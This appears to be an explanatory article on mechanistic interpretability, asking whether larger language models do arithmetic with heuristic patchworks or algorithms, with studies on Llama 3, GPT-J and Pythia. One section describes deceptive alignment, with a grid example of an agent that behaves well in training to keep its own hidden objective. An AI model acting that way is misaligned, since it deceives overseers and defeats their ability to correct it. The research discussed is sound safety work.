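# Do larger language models replace heuristics with algorithms?

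## Heuristics, algorithms and how researchers tell them apart inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. Training sets the network's parameters, which number in the billions in large models, but developers don't choose the procedure those parameters carry out. A model that completes "47 + 38 =" with 85 may have stored that sum. It may combine rough rules about sizes and last digits, or it may work through something like the addition that children learn at school. The output is the same in each case. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, try to find out which method the model uses.

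Researchers disagree about whether language models use heuristics or algorithms, and even more about whether this changes as models grow. More parameters give a network room for a general procedure that a small network cannot hold, but also for more special cases. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) argues that storage capacity puts little limit on how many mechanisms language models acquire, so several mechanisms of very uneven quality typically work on one task at once. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the models it examined do arithmetic with "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". The disagreement persists partly because many studies were never designed to compare model sizes, and partly because researchers use the terms differently.

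### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For instance, Meta's Llama 3 8B has a single token for every whole number up to 1,000. Each token becomes a long list of numbers called a vector, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers.

Every layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions in the text. In "A scared, winged creature", a head can carry information from "scared" and "winged" to the position of "creature", where it makes "flies" a more likely next word than "debates". The MLP then works on each position separately. It contains thousands of neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the position's vector and adds something to that vector. After the last layer, the model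 turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token it could produce. One run through the layers is called a forward pass and yields one token. The values computed along the way are the model's activations. They change with the input, while the parameters stay fixed.

Attention heads and neurons add their outputs to the same running vector, so many weak contributions can together determine an answer that none of them would determine alone.

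### Three ways to add two numbers

A lookup table for addition stores each pair of numbers with its sum. It needs a million entries to cover pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, and it has no answer for a pair outside the table.

A heuristic is a narrow rule that responds to one pattern in the input and makes some answers more likely. In the earlier example, 47 + 38, one rule might respond to a first number in the forties and a second in the thirties, and raise the score of every answer in the range 70–88. Another responds to the last digits 7 and 8 and raises every answer that ends in 5, so 75 and 85 are then tied. A third responds when the first number is at least 45 and the second at least 35, and raises every answer of 80 or more, so 85 gets the highest score. None of the three rules is enough to pick out 85 alone. A mechanism that adds up many heuristics in this way is a heuristic patchwork,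 which Nikankin and colleagues call a "bag of heuristics".

An algorithm is a single procedure that gives the right answer for a whole class of inputs, including inputs that never appeared in training. In column addition, for example, you add the units, write down the last digit of the sum, carry the rest, and repeat in the next column to the left. The same steps work for 47 + 38 and for a pair of twenty-digit numbers.

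The borders between these are less firm than the definitions suggest. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, count a rule as a heuristic if it departs from the correct rule on at least one input. They asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" A rule that looks only at the numerals picks 110 cm, and a rule that looks only at the units picks 1.2 m. The correct rule uses a margin:

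margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two numerals, and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of their units. A positive margin means that the first quantity is larger. In the example, the numerals contribute about 1.96 and the units −2, so the margin is −0.04 and 1.2 m is slightly larger. Either bracket alone is a heuristic, but their exact sum is the correct rule, so a network that added them at full precision would be running an algorithm.

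Sasaki and colleagues found that a cruder sum described the models better. Across all comparisons of metric lengths by Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, the exact margin accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in how strongly the model favoured one answer over the other. Two cues that recorded only which numeral and which unit was larger accounted for 82 per cent. On close comparisons, which distinguish the two accounts much better than easy ones, the figures were 2 and 76 per cent. The general pattern also held in Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters and in Olmo-3 models of 7 and 32 billion, which is some evidence that size alone did not lead models to convert units exactly on this task. They caution, however, that a formula that predicts a model's answers does not uniquely identify the computation behind them.

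Lookup tables, patchworks of heuristics and algorithms are best seen as points on a continuum. A lookup table is a set of rules that each respond to a single input, and these rules become heuristics when they respond to wider patterns. A patchwork with enough heuristics gets every sum in a test right, and no test on those inputs can distinguish it from column addition. Some of its rules may hold without exception, as the one about last digits does. The mechanisms can still differ in how many inputs they cover and in what happens beyond those inputs.

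### Signs of consolidation

Consolidation is the replacement of many narrow heuristics by fewer mechanisms that cover more inputs or contexts. A related change, from a lookup table to an algorithm, is well documented in one small network, but it happened during training and had nothing to do with size. Beckmann and Queloz describe the experiment, in which Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a single-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around after 112 as hours do on a clock. The network soon got every training example right but did poorly on all other sums. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply.

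The researchers switched off parts of the network at different stages, which let them track the stored answers and the general mechanism separately. The general mechanism formed first, while the stored answers were still in place. Accuracy on unseen sums became perfect only later, as a training penalty on large parameters removed the stored answers. The network was therefore changing internally for a long time with little effect on its test results.

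Three observations would count as signs of consolidation between a smaller and a larger model:

- *Coverage*: one mechanism handles inputs that many mechanisms handled before, as when a single carrying step does the work of dozens of rules about ranges.
- *Reuse*: the same mechanism operates in different contexts. Induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated sequences, are a simple case. If "Michael Jordan" has appeared in a text, they raise the score of "Jordan" after the next "Michael", and they do the same for strings of random tokens.
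- *Reach*: answers stay right outside the familiar range, for instance on numbers longer than any in the training data.

Reach is hard to judge for commercial models, because outsiders rarely know what the training data contained.

Higher accuracy alone does not show that a larger model has replaced heuristics with an algorithm. The model could get more sums right by holding more rules with narrower ranges, which would be the opposite of consolidation. Beckmann and Queloz argue more generally that researchers cannot tell from even broad behavioural success whether a few unifying mechanisms or many shallow ones produced it. They have to examine the model's internals to find out.

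### How researchers look inside

The basic tool is activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state with the state from another input. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one component with the saved values. If the output moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. The experiment cannot identify components that respond the same way to both prompts, such as any that detect that the sentence is in English, so its results hold only for the kind of prompts tested.

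Ablation is a blunter method, in which researchers switch a component off, by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs, and see what the model can no longer do. For example, a researcher might fix one neuron at its average over many arithmetic problems and check whether the model still completes "226 − 68 =" with 158. The results can mislead because some models have backup heads that take over when the head that normally does the job is ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect. Ablation can also mislead when a model uses many overlapping rules, since removing any one of them may change very little.

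Patching and ablation lead to a circuit, the part of a network that is enough to reproduce its behaviour on one task. Faithfulness measures how nearly it does so. Nikankin and colleagues ablate everything outside the circuit and compute

faithfulness = (S_circuit − S_none) / (S_full − S_none)

where S is the score of the correct answer as a fraction of the highest score. The three terms refer to the circuit alone, the model with every component ablated, and the intact model. Their arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B reached 0.96 on average. Such a figure means that the circuit contains nearly all of the mechanism. It leaves open whether that mechanism is a patchwork or an algorithm, which depends on what the parts inside the circuit do. Nor do faithfulness figures from different papers compare directly. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training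 and Scale*, replace what lies outside the circuit with activations from a contrasting prompt instead of averages, and they accept a circuit once it reaches 80 per cent of the full model's performance.

Researchers use probing to find out what information a model's activations contain. They train a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict some fact from the activations. Nikankin and colleagues, for example, trained probes to predict the answer to a sum, and in Llama 3 8B these succeeded only at the final position, from layer 16 onwards. A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information, since later layers may not draw on it. The probe can also do part of the computation itself. If the activations encode only 47 and 38, a powerful enough probe can learn to add them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge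 caution about drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by changing that information and checking how the output changes. They did this with Othello-GPT, a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Probes could read the state of the board from its activations, but this was weak evidence that the model used it. When researchers changed the internal record of a disc from black to white, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board, which is evidence that it used the record to choose moves.

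Single neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated patterns. Researchers therefore train a transcoder, an added network that imitates an MLP layer but keeps only a few of its many units active at a time. These units, called features, tend to represent recognisable concepts. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one feature might respond to the name and another to the idea of sport, and a researcher can trace how each raises the score of "basketball". However, this analysis misses anything in the original layer that the transcoder fails to reproduce.

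### What a fair comparison of sizes needs

To attribute a change in mechanism to size, a study must use one model family, the same training data and the same method at each size. Families differ in ways that directly affect the mechanisms. For example, Qwen3 mostly splits numbers into single digits, whereas Olmo-3 mainly groups digits in threes. A rule that responds to a whole number therefore works from different tokens in each family, whatever the parameter count.

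*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, found that the choice of metric and patching technique can lead to different interpretability results. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a well-known technique that corrupts the input with random noise, where slightly less noise lets the model still recover the right answer. If one team studies a small model and another studies a large one, their findings may differ because of the methods they used.

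The choice of prompts can also distort comparisons between model sizes. Nikankin and colleagues analysed only sums that the model got right, which makes sense for explaining right answers. But a larger model gets more sums right, including harder ones, so the same filter would select different sums at each size.

The study by Tigges and colleagues comes close to the ideal. They used Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints saved throughout training on 300 billion tokens, and applied one circuit-finding method to models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But they had to use a fast approximation to patching, because more accurate methods need more computation as models grow, and they left the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models out of the circuit search to save computation. Careful comparisons of this kind take the least computation on models far smaller than the ones people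 use.

### Mesa-optimizers and deceptive alignment

Safety researchers care particularly about algorithms that optimize. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Training is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches for parameters that perform well. If the trained network is also an optimizer, it is called a mesa-optimizer, and its objective, the mesa-objective, may differ from the training objective.

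Deceptive alignment occurs when a mesa-optimizer whose objective differs from the training objective behaves well in training to keep its own. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with an agent on a small grid. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over five rounds. Training can alter the agent only after the first two rounds. If the agent heads for B straight away, training changes its objective to A, and it will have reached B once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. The example assumes that the agent knows all this and that its objective extends beyond the current round.

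General search matters here because the definitions of mesa-optimizer and deceptive alignment depend on it. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, so behaviour alone cannot show whether a system is one. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without optimizing anything. They contrast a mesa-optimizer with "a network of highly-tuned heuristics", which may perform just as well in training but does not compare plans against an objective of its own. A model containing only such heuristics could not be deceptively aligned in their sense, though it could still do harm in other ways. Evidence of general search would make deceptive alignment a real possibility, but would not show what the objective was or how likely deception was. Evidence of an algorithm is weaker than evidence of search, because some algorithms, such as column addition, do not weigh alternatives.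 Hubinger and colleagues also left open whether search is necessary, or sufficient, for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

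## Arithmetic in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3: many small rules

Arithmetic is a good first case because the correct procedures are familiar and researchers can generate as many problems as they like. Nikankin and colleagues studied GPT-J (an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B, and the versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. None of these models had special training in arithmetic. Each problem was two whole numbers from 0 to 300 joined by +, −, × or ÷ and followed by an equals sign. The answer had to fit in a single token, so the model had to compute it in one forward pass, without writing out any steps.

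### How Llama 3 8B gets from 226 − 68 to 158

One of the problems was "226 − 68 =", which Llama 3 8B completes correctly with 158. To find the components responsible, the researchers patched in activations from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", one component at a time. They then measured how far the model's probabilities moved from 158 towards 38:

effect = ½ × [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ]

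P is a probability before the patch, and P\* is that probability after it. If a patch doubles the probability of 38 and halves the probability of 158, both fractions and the effect equal 1.

Only a few attention heads had large effects, and the most general of them copy information to the final position, where the equals sign is. One head in layer 16 copies information about the first number, one in layer 15 the second number, and one in layer 2 the operator. The circuit worked just as well when the researchers blocked earlier attention between the positions of the numbers and the operator. So 226, the minus sign and 68 reach the final position separately, and the subtraction can begin only there. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20.

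By then the first MLP has added some information about each number. One of its neurons responds to numbers near 17 or 170, another to numbers above 100, and another to numbers that end in 8.

The MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. Each neuron there has a fixed output vector, which it adds to the running vector in proportion to its activation. Researchers can convert the output vector into token scores to see which answers the neuron makes more likely. For example, neuron 12,439 in layer 24 is highly active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Another neuron responds to subtractions with results ending in 8.

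Together these two rules favour 158, 168 and 178 over every other answer. A neuron for results whose middle digit is 5 would break the tie in favour of 158, and so would a neuron for results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The model uses many more neurons, each of which makes 158 only slightly more likely.

Some neurons contribute less directly. One in layer 16 responds when the second number of a subtraction ends in 8, but the answers it promotes most include 369, 271 and 761, which are unrelated to the problem. Nikankin and colleagues call such rules indirect heuristics, and think they often supply information to later layers instead of directly promoting an answer.

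### What the rules look like

The researchers looked through plots of neuron activity and sorted the patterns they saw into five types. All the examples below come from Llama 3 8B.

| Type of rule | The neuron responds when… | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a number in the problem, or the result, lies in a certain interval | subtractions with a result from 150 to 180 |
| Remainder | a number or the result leaves a certain remainder after division by a small number | subtractions with a result divisible by 8; raises 192, 384 and 288 most |
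| Digit pattern | a number or the result has certain digits in certain places | subtractions whose second number ends in 8 |
| Identical operands | the two numbers are equal | subtractions such as 75 − 75; raises 0 |
| Multi-result | the result belongs to a small set of unrelated values (division only) | divisions with a result of 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

They then checked automatically which neurons fitted which rules. If a rule covered 500 problems, for instance, they took the 500 problems on which a neuron had the most effect and counted how many of them the rule covered. They labelled the neuron with that rule if the count was at least 60 per cent, and a neuron could have several labels. For each operator they tested the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers, 3,200 in all, and 91 per cent fitted at least one rule.

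That figure depends on the list of rules. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, applied the same matching method to 320 neurons that Llama 3 8B uses for addition, but allowed only rules about single digits of the result, and could label only 66 of the neurons. The two results are compatible, since the shorter list leaves out ranges, most remainders and everything about the two operands. But Du and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could read each digit of the result from the activity of all 320 neurons with over 90 per cent accuracy. Many neurons may therefore carry information about a digit without responding most strongly to it, and a method that uses only the strongest responses will miss this. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge a more general problem, that people chose rule types they could recognise and the model may divide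 up the numbers in other ways.

### Switching rules off

A neuron can fit a rule without affecting the answer, so Nikankin and colleagues first checked that the important neurons were sufficient. The circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96 with whole MLPs, and this stayed high when they kept only about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5 per cent) in each of the later layers. The sets of important neurons for different operators overlapped by only about half, even for addition and subtraction. A single general procedure could have used much the same neurons for both, since subtracting a number is the same as adding its negative.

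They then switched off all the neurons of one rule at a time and tested the model on 100 problems that fitted the rule and 100 that did not. Switching off an addition rule left average accuracy at 56 per cent on problems that fitted it and 86 per cent on the others. For subtraction the figures were 64 and 88 per cent, for division 78 and 91, and for multiplication 80 and 89. Across all rules, switching one off lowered accuracy on problems that fitted it by an average of 29 points, from an initial 95 per cent.

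Most answers therefore stay correct without any one rule, as one would expect from a patchwork of overlapping rules. Some neurons also don't respond to some of the problems their rule covers, so switching them off has no effect on those problems.

For each problem, the researchers also worked out from the two numbers and the correct answer which rules should apply, then switched off the neurons that best fitted those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons from rules that did not apply. This is stronger evidence than the 91 per cent, because the researchers used the rule types to predict which neurons each problem would need. The neurons are also needed as a group. When Du and colleagues switched off their 320 addition neurons, accuracy fell from 92 to 0.3 per cent, while switching off 320 random neurons had no effect.

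These tests don't show how the neurons come to respond to the right problems, though, and many of the rules concern the result itself. A neuron that responds when a difference lies between 150 and 180 needs at least a rough estimate of that difference, which is fairly easy to get from the sizes of the two numbers. For a neuron to respond to results ending in 8, the model must already have combined the last digits of 226 and 68 in some way. Switching such neurons off shows that the model needs them to produce its answer, but an algorithm in earlier layers could, in principle, pass its result to neurons that look exactly like these.

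Du and colleagues found some evidence of more structure beneath the rules by trying to make the model give particular wrong answers. For "120 + 16 =", they switched off the 50 neurons most closely tied to results ending in 6, and set the 50 most closely tied to results ending in 7 to their usual level for such results. The model then answered 137 instead of 136. Changing the last digit this way worked in 81 per cent of cases, and changing the tens digit worked in 68 per cent.

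But the success rate depended heavily on which digits they swapped. They could turn a final 0 into a 1 in 99 per cent of cases and into a 9 in 93 per cent, but into a 5 in only 37 per cent and into a 4 in 30 per cent. If the model had a separate rule for each digit and nothing else, 4 should be about as easy to reach as 9. The pattern looks more like digits arranged in a circle, with 0 next to both 1 and 9 and far from 4 and 5. Du and colleagues suspect a link to the theory that models represent numbers as rotations, which offers one explanation of how models combine the last digits.

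### Why the patchwork gets some problems wrong

Llama 3 8B gets about 5 per cent of these problems wrong, while column arithmetic, done correctly, makes no errors. Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations. The model might have too few rules for some problems. Or it might have enough rules that support the right answer too weakly, either because a neuron stays inactive on a problem that fits its rule or because it adds little to that answer's score.

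They compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, the problems it got wrong matched more rule neurons than the ones it got right, so the errors did not come from a lack of rules. But the neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly lower on the problems it got wrong.

Both the difference and the sample were small. The measure also covered only the right answer's score, while the model's choice depends on how that score compares with the scores of other answers. If 168 scores nearly as high as the correct answer, 158, a small shortfall in the score for 158 is enough to produce a mistake. Still, the result suggests that more rules alone would not make a larger model more accurate. It would need neurons that respond more reliably or that separate neighbouring answers better.

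### How the rules build up in training

The small network described earlier, which learned addition modulo 113, first memorized its answers and later relied on a general mechanism. A large model might go through a similar change, and a study of only the finished model would miss it. Nikankin and colleagues therefore examined saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. They started at step 23,000, the earliest point at which the model did arithmetic reasonably well, and checked every 10,000 steps until training ended at step 143,000.

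The rules accumulated gradually. At each successive checkpoint, more of the final rule neurons already followed their final rule. Earlier checkpoints also contained rule neurons that later dropped out, but the neurons that lasted to the end accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the rule neurons' total contribution at each checkpoint.

To look for a competing mechanism, Nikankin and colleagues repeated the test that selects neurons separately for each problem. At every checkpoint, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. If the model had also had an algorithm that did not depend on these neurons, it should still have got some answers right. The researchers conclude that the model used the patchwork throughout training, and they call another, algorithm-based mechanism "unlikely".

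The study does not cover the first 23,000 training steps, about a sixth of the total. Even at the end of training, Pythia-6.9B gets only 30 per cent of additions and 4 per cent of subtractions right, so nobody would expect it to contain a working subtraction algorithm. The checkpoints show how a weak model acquired its rules, but it is unknown whether Llama 3 8B went through the same stages on the way to 95 per cent accuracy. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that models may learn simple rules early and then keep reinforcing them, in which case better arithmetic might require fundamental changes to training or architecture.

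### From 8 to 70 billion parameters

Nikankin and colleagues repeated their main experiments on all four models and found the same kind of circuit in each. A few heads bring the numbers and the operator to the final position, and a small set of neurons in the later layers produces the answer. The accuracy of the models differed widely, however (figures in per cent):

| Model | + | − | × | ÷ | All problems |
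|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 23 | 9 | 46 | 64 | 37 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30 | 4 | 27 | 75 | 43 |
| Llama 3 8B | 97 | 96 | 84 | 92 | 95 |
| Llama 3 70B | 97 | 99 | 99 | 73 | 88 |

The division scores of the two weaker models are misleadingly high because the study counted only the whole-number part of each quotient, which was 0 for half of the divisions.

The largest jump in the table, from Pythia-6.9B to Llama 3 8B, has little to do with size. Llama 3 8B is only slightly bigger but gets more than twice as many problems right. Differences in training or in how the models split numbers into tokens could explain the gap. Both models appear to rely on a patchwork of rules, so a patchwork can range from bad to quite good at arithmetic, and accuracy can rise a lot without a change in the kind of mechanism.

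From 8 to 70 billion parameters, multiplication improved from 84 to 99 per cent and subtraction from 96 to 99, while addition stayed at 97. Division fell from 92 to 73 per cent, which lowered the overall figure from 95 to 88. Nikankin and colleagues do not explain the fall.

Internally, Llama 3 70B resembled the smaller Llama 3 model more than GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B did. In both Llama models, a probe could read the answer from about halfway through the layers (layer 39 of 80 in the larger model). Switching off the neurons that fitted a problem also had a stronger effect in Llama 3 70B than in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. The researchers conjecture that Llama 3 70B has a more sophisticated patchwork of rules, perhaps because of its size and more modern training. The comparison cannot separate these two causes, because GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B are both much smaller and older than Llama 3 70B.

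The comparison within the Llama 3 family is fairer. Llama 3 70B, with nearly nine times as many parameters as the 8-billion-parameter model, still relied on neurons that fit the same kinds of rules, on problems that a child could do with column arithmetic. Size alone therefore did not guarantee a switch to an algorithm. But two models are too few to show a trend, and the researchers did not measure the signs of consolidation. They do not report how many rules the larger model has or how many problems each rule covers. It could have fewer and broader rules than the smaller model, or more and narrower ones, and the knockout test would give much the same result. The researchers also did not test numbers above 300, where an algorithm should have an advantage.

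Du and colleagues also found no steady trend across model sizes. Their swaps of the last digit worked in 49 per cent of cases in a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, 81 per cent in Llama 3 8B and 42 per cent in Llama 3 70B. The figure for the largest model may be low because it spreads each digit over more neurons. The procedure could also explain it, because the researchers developed the method on Llama 3 8B and started from 640 candidate neurons in the largest model instead of 320.

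Column arithmetic works on separate digits, but all four models receive 226 as a single token and would first have to split it into digits. Nikankin and colleagues therefore warn that models which read numbers digit by digit might work differently. Their result may partly reflect how Llama 3 splits text into tokens, which is the same at 8 and 70 billion parameters.

### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

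All the problems so far used bare symbols. If a model had learned separate rules for the same subtraction written as "226 − 68 =", as a line of Python code and as a story about someone who spends 68 of 226 coins, each rule would be even narrower. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested for this in Llama 3 8B and in Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

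The way a problem is written affects accuracy. Llama 3 8B solved 97 per cent of multiplications written as code, but 75 per cent of the same ones in symbols and 65 per cent as word problems. The smallest model solved 73, 21 and 48 per cent, respectively.

For each form, Naganna and colleagues ranked the neurons by their effect on the answer and compared the lists. The lists overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer and less further down, so the most important neurons tended to be shared. The model kept nearly all of its performance on addition and subtraction when the researchers ablated only the other neurons in the later layers, but performance fell quickly when they ablated only the shared neurons.

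Naganna and colleagues also took problems that a model solved in one form but failed in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. In Llama 3 8B, this corrected more than 97 per cent of the failed additions and subtractions written in symbols and 80 to 85 per cent of the multiplications, while copying activations from random neurons corrected almost none. They infer that the failures come from different activity in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits.

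The experiment supports a shared last stage, but it is weaker evidence of where the failures begin. When researchers copy the activations of answer-writing neurons from a successful run, they copy the answer too. This would work just as well if the original mistake happened earlier, for instance in how the model processed the input numbers. The study did not analyze attention heads or earlier layers.

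A neuron can also take part in all three forms without following the same rule in each. In Llama 3 8B, only 31 per cent of the shared neurons, averaged over the four operators, had exactly the same set of rule families in symbols, words and code, compared with 1 to 5 per cent expected by chance. This measure is strict because a neuron may have several rule-family labels, and a difference in one counts as a mismatch. Partial overlap between labels averaged 75 per cent for a pair of forms.

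This agreement grows with model size. Averaged over the operators, exact matches rise from 17 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 23 per cent at 3 billion and 31 per cent at 8 billion, though they hardly change for multiplication. The kinds of rule also change with size. For additions written in symbols, 56 per cent of the labels in the smallest model concern the result, compared with 76 and 79 per cent in the larger two. Naganna and colleagues emphasise the similarity of the three models and make no claim about either trend.

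Greater agreement could be modest evidence that models reuse the same rules in more contexts as they grow. But less accurate models may have noisier neurons, which would lower the agreement even if the mechanism were the same. The two smaller models also come from a later release than the largest, so size is not the only difference. Even if the trend is real, what the larger model reuses is still a collection of rules about ranges, remainders and digits.

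## Addition in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1: numbers as rotations

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied almost the same models as Nikankin and colleagues and reported finding an algorithm. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Each answer again fits in one token. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent.

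The first two scores are far above the 23 and 30 per cent that Nikankin and colleagues measured for addition. The addition problems in this test used smaller numbers, and the prompt included an instruction ("Output ONLY a number" for GPT-J and Pythia), which raised accuracy a lot.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark first studied how GPT-J represents a single number. They took the vectors for the numbers from 0 to about 360 after the first layer and applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different lengths. The strongest short waves repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, so the vectors for 7, 17 and 27 share a component, as do the vectors for all even numbers. From 0 to 99, the vectors also moved steadily in one direction as the number grew.

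A spiral staircase combines these two properties, since you keep returning to the same side of it while you climb. Kantamneni and Tegmark accordingly modelled each number *a* as a point on a generalized helix:

h(a) = C × [ a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100) ]

Here h(a) is the model's vector at the position of the number, and C is a matrix of coefficients the researchers fitted to the activations. The first term in the brackets is linear. Each pair of cosine and sine places the number on a circle, with one full turn every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. The researchers included the period of 100 partly because that wave was strong and partly because our number system is decimal. The formula describes GPT-J's 4,096-entry vectors with nine quantities.

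### Working 17 + 25 on the dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by turning these dials. They call the procedure the Clock algorithm, after the explanation that Nanda and colleagues gave for the small network that learned addition modulo 113. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, it has four steps:

1. The model represents 17 and 25 as helices, each at its own position in the text.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy both helices to the final position.
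3. The MLPs in layers 14–18 combine them into the helix for 42.
4. The MLPs in layers 19–27, with a few attention heads, turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

In the third step, the model adds the angles. On the period-10 dial, each unit is 36°, so 17 is at 252° after one full turn, and 25 is at 180° after two. These angles add up to 432°, which is a full turn plus 72°, or two units past zero, so the answer ends in 2. On the period-100 dial, each unit is 3.6°, so 17 is at 61.2° and 25 is at 90°. The total is 151.2°, which is the position of 42.

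A perfectly precise period-100 dial would be enough for answers below 100, but 41 and 43 are only 3.6° away from 42, so a slight error gives the wrong answer. The period-10 dial separates neighbouring numbers by 36° but can't distinguish 42 from 32 or 52. If it supplies the last digit, the period-100 dial only has to be accurate to within about 18°. The other two dials support the last digit by indicating that the answer is even and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, which is true only of numbers ending in 2. Adding numbers this way involves no separate carrying step.

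The four dials can't distinguish numbers that differ by 100, such as 42 and 142, which have the same position on all of them. The model needs something else to tell these numbers apart, such as the linear term. The effect of many GPT-J neurons on the scores of possible answers also rose and fell with a period of 200, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think this may serve the same purpose.

Adding numbers along a straight line requires much more precision than adding them as rotations, although it seems simpler. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a line fitted GPT-J's number vectors very closely (R² = 0.997). But when they added numbers by their positions on that line, they got fewer than 20 per cent of the sums with answers below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80 per cent right.

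### Does GPT-J use the helix?

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, then replaced the new number's vector in the model with the one their formula gives for the original number. They measured how much this raised the model's score for the original answer.

They compared this with patching in the whole original vector, and with a nine-dimensional approximation from principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions in which the vectors vary most, whatever shape they form, which makes it a demanding baseline. The figures are the rise in the right answer's score at the best layer:

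| Task | Whole vector | PCA | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a ÷ 5 (whole part only) | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| x − a = 0, solve for x | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86 per cent of the whole vector's effect and PCA recovered 74 per cent. The helix did worse than PCA on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation, although the equation only requires the model to repeat a number. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that number vectors probably contain structure the helix misses, and they limit their claim to addition.

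A helix with nine adjustable terms might fit almost anything, so they also ran two controls. They fitted the helix to 80 per cent of the numbers and used it to patch in the other 20 per cent, and it still beat PCA. When they shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, the helix had no causal effect.

### The step nobody has seen

Both studies found that a few attention heads move the numbers to the final position, where the MLPs compute the answer. In GPT-J, 20 of the 448 heads provided 84 per cent of the heads' combined effect, and 11 of those 20 mainly carried the two original numbers.

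Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that GPT-J got 80 per cent of the prompts right when they left about 1 per cent of its neurons unchanged and fixed all the others at their averages. The input to these neurons rose and fell in waves as the two numbers and their sum changed, again with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When the researchers replaced the real inputs with fitted waves, the model performed about 75 per cent as well as it did with the real ones.

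They could not find out how the MLPs combine two helices into one. They suspect that the network uses identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

On the period-10 dial, 17 and 25 are at 252° and 180°, so the right-hand side is (−0.31 × −1) − (−0.95 × 0) = 0.31, which is the cosine of 72°. But the researchers could not isolate this calculation in the model. They also note that some one-layer networks do modular addition with the Pizza algorithm, which combines the numbers differently. Their evidence shows the third step's inputs and outputs, but several procedures could produce those outputs from those inputs.

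The evidence is also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, where the helix of the sum explained the activations at the final position less well than in GPT-J and Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the cause is Llama's gated MLP, in which each neuron multiplies two signals instead of passing on just one. They also note that the most important neurons Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B look different from those in GPT-J. They think Llama probably uses modified algorithms, but did not investigate further. The Clock account is therefore least well supported for Llama, the most accurate of the three models. The Llama family is also where the evidence for a patchwork of heuristics is most detailed.

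### Rules as pieces of a dial

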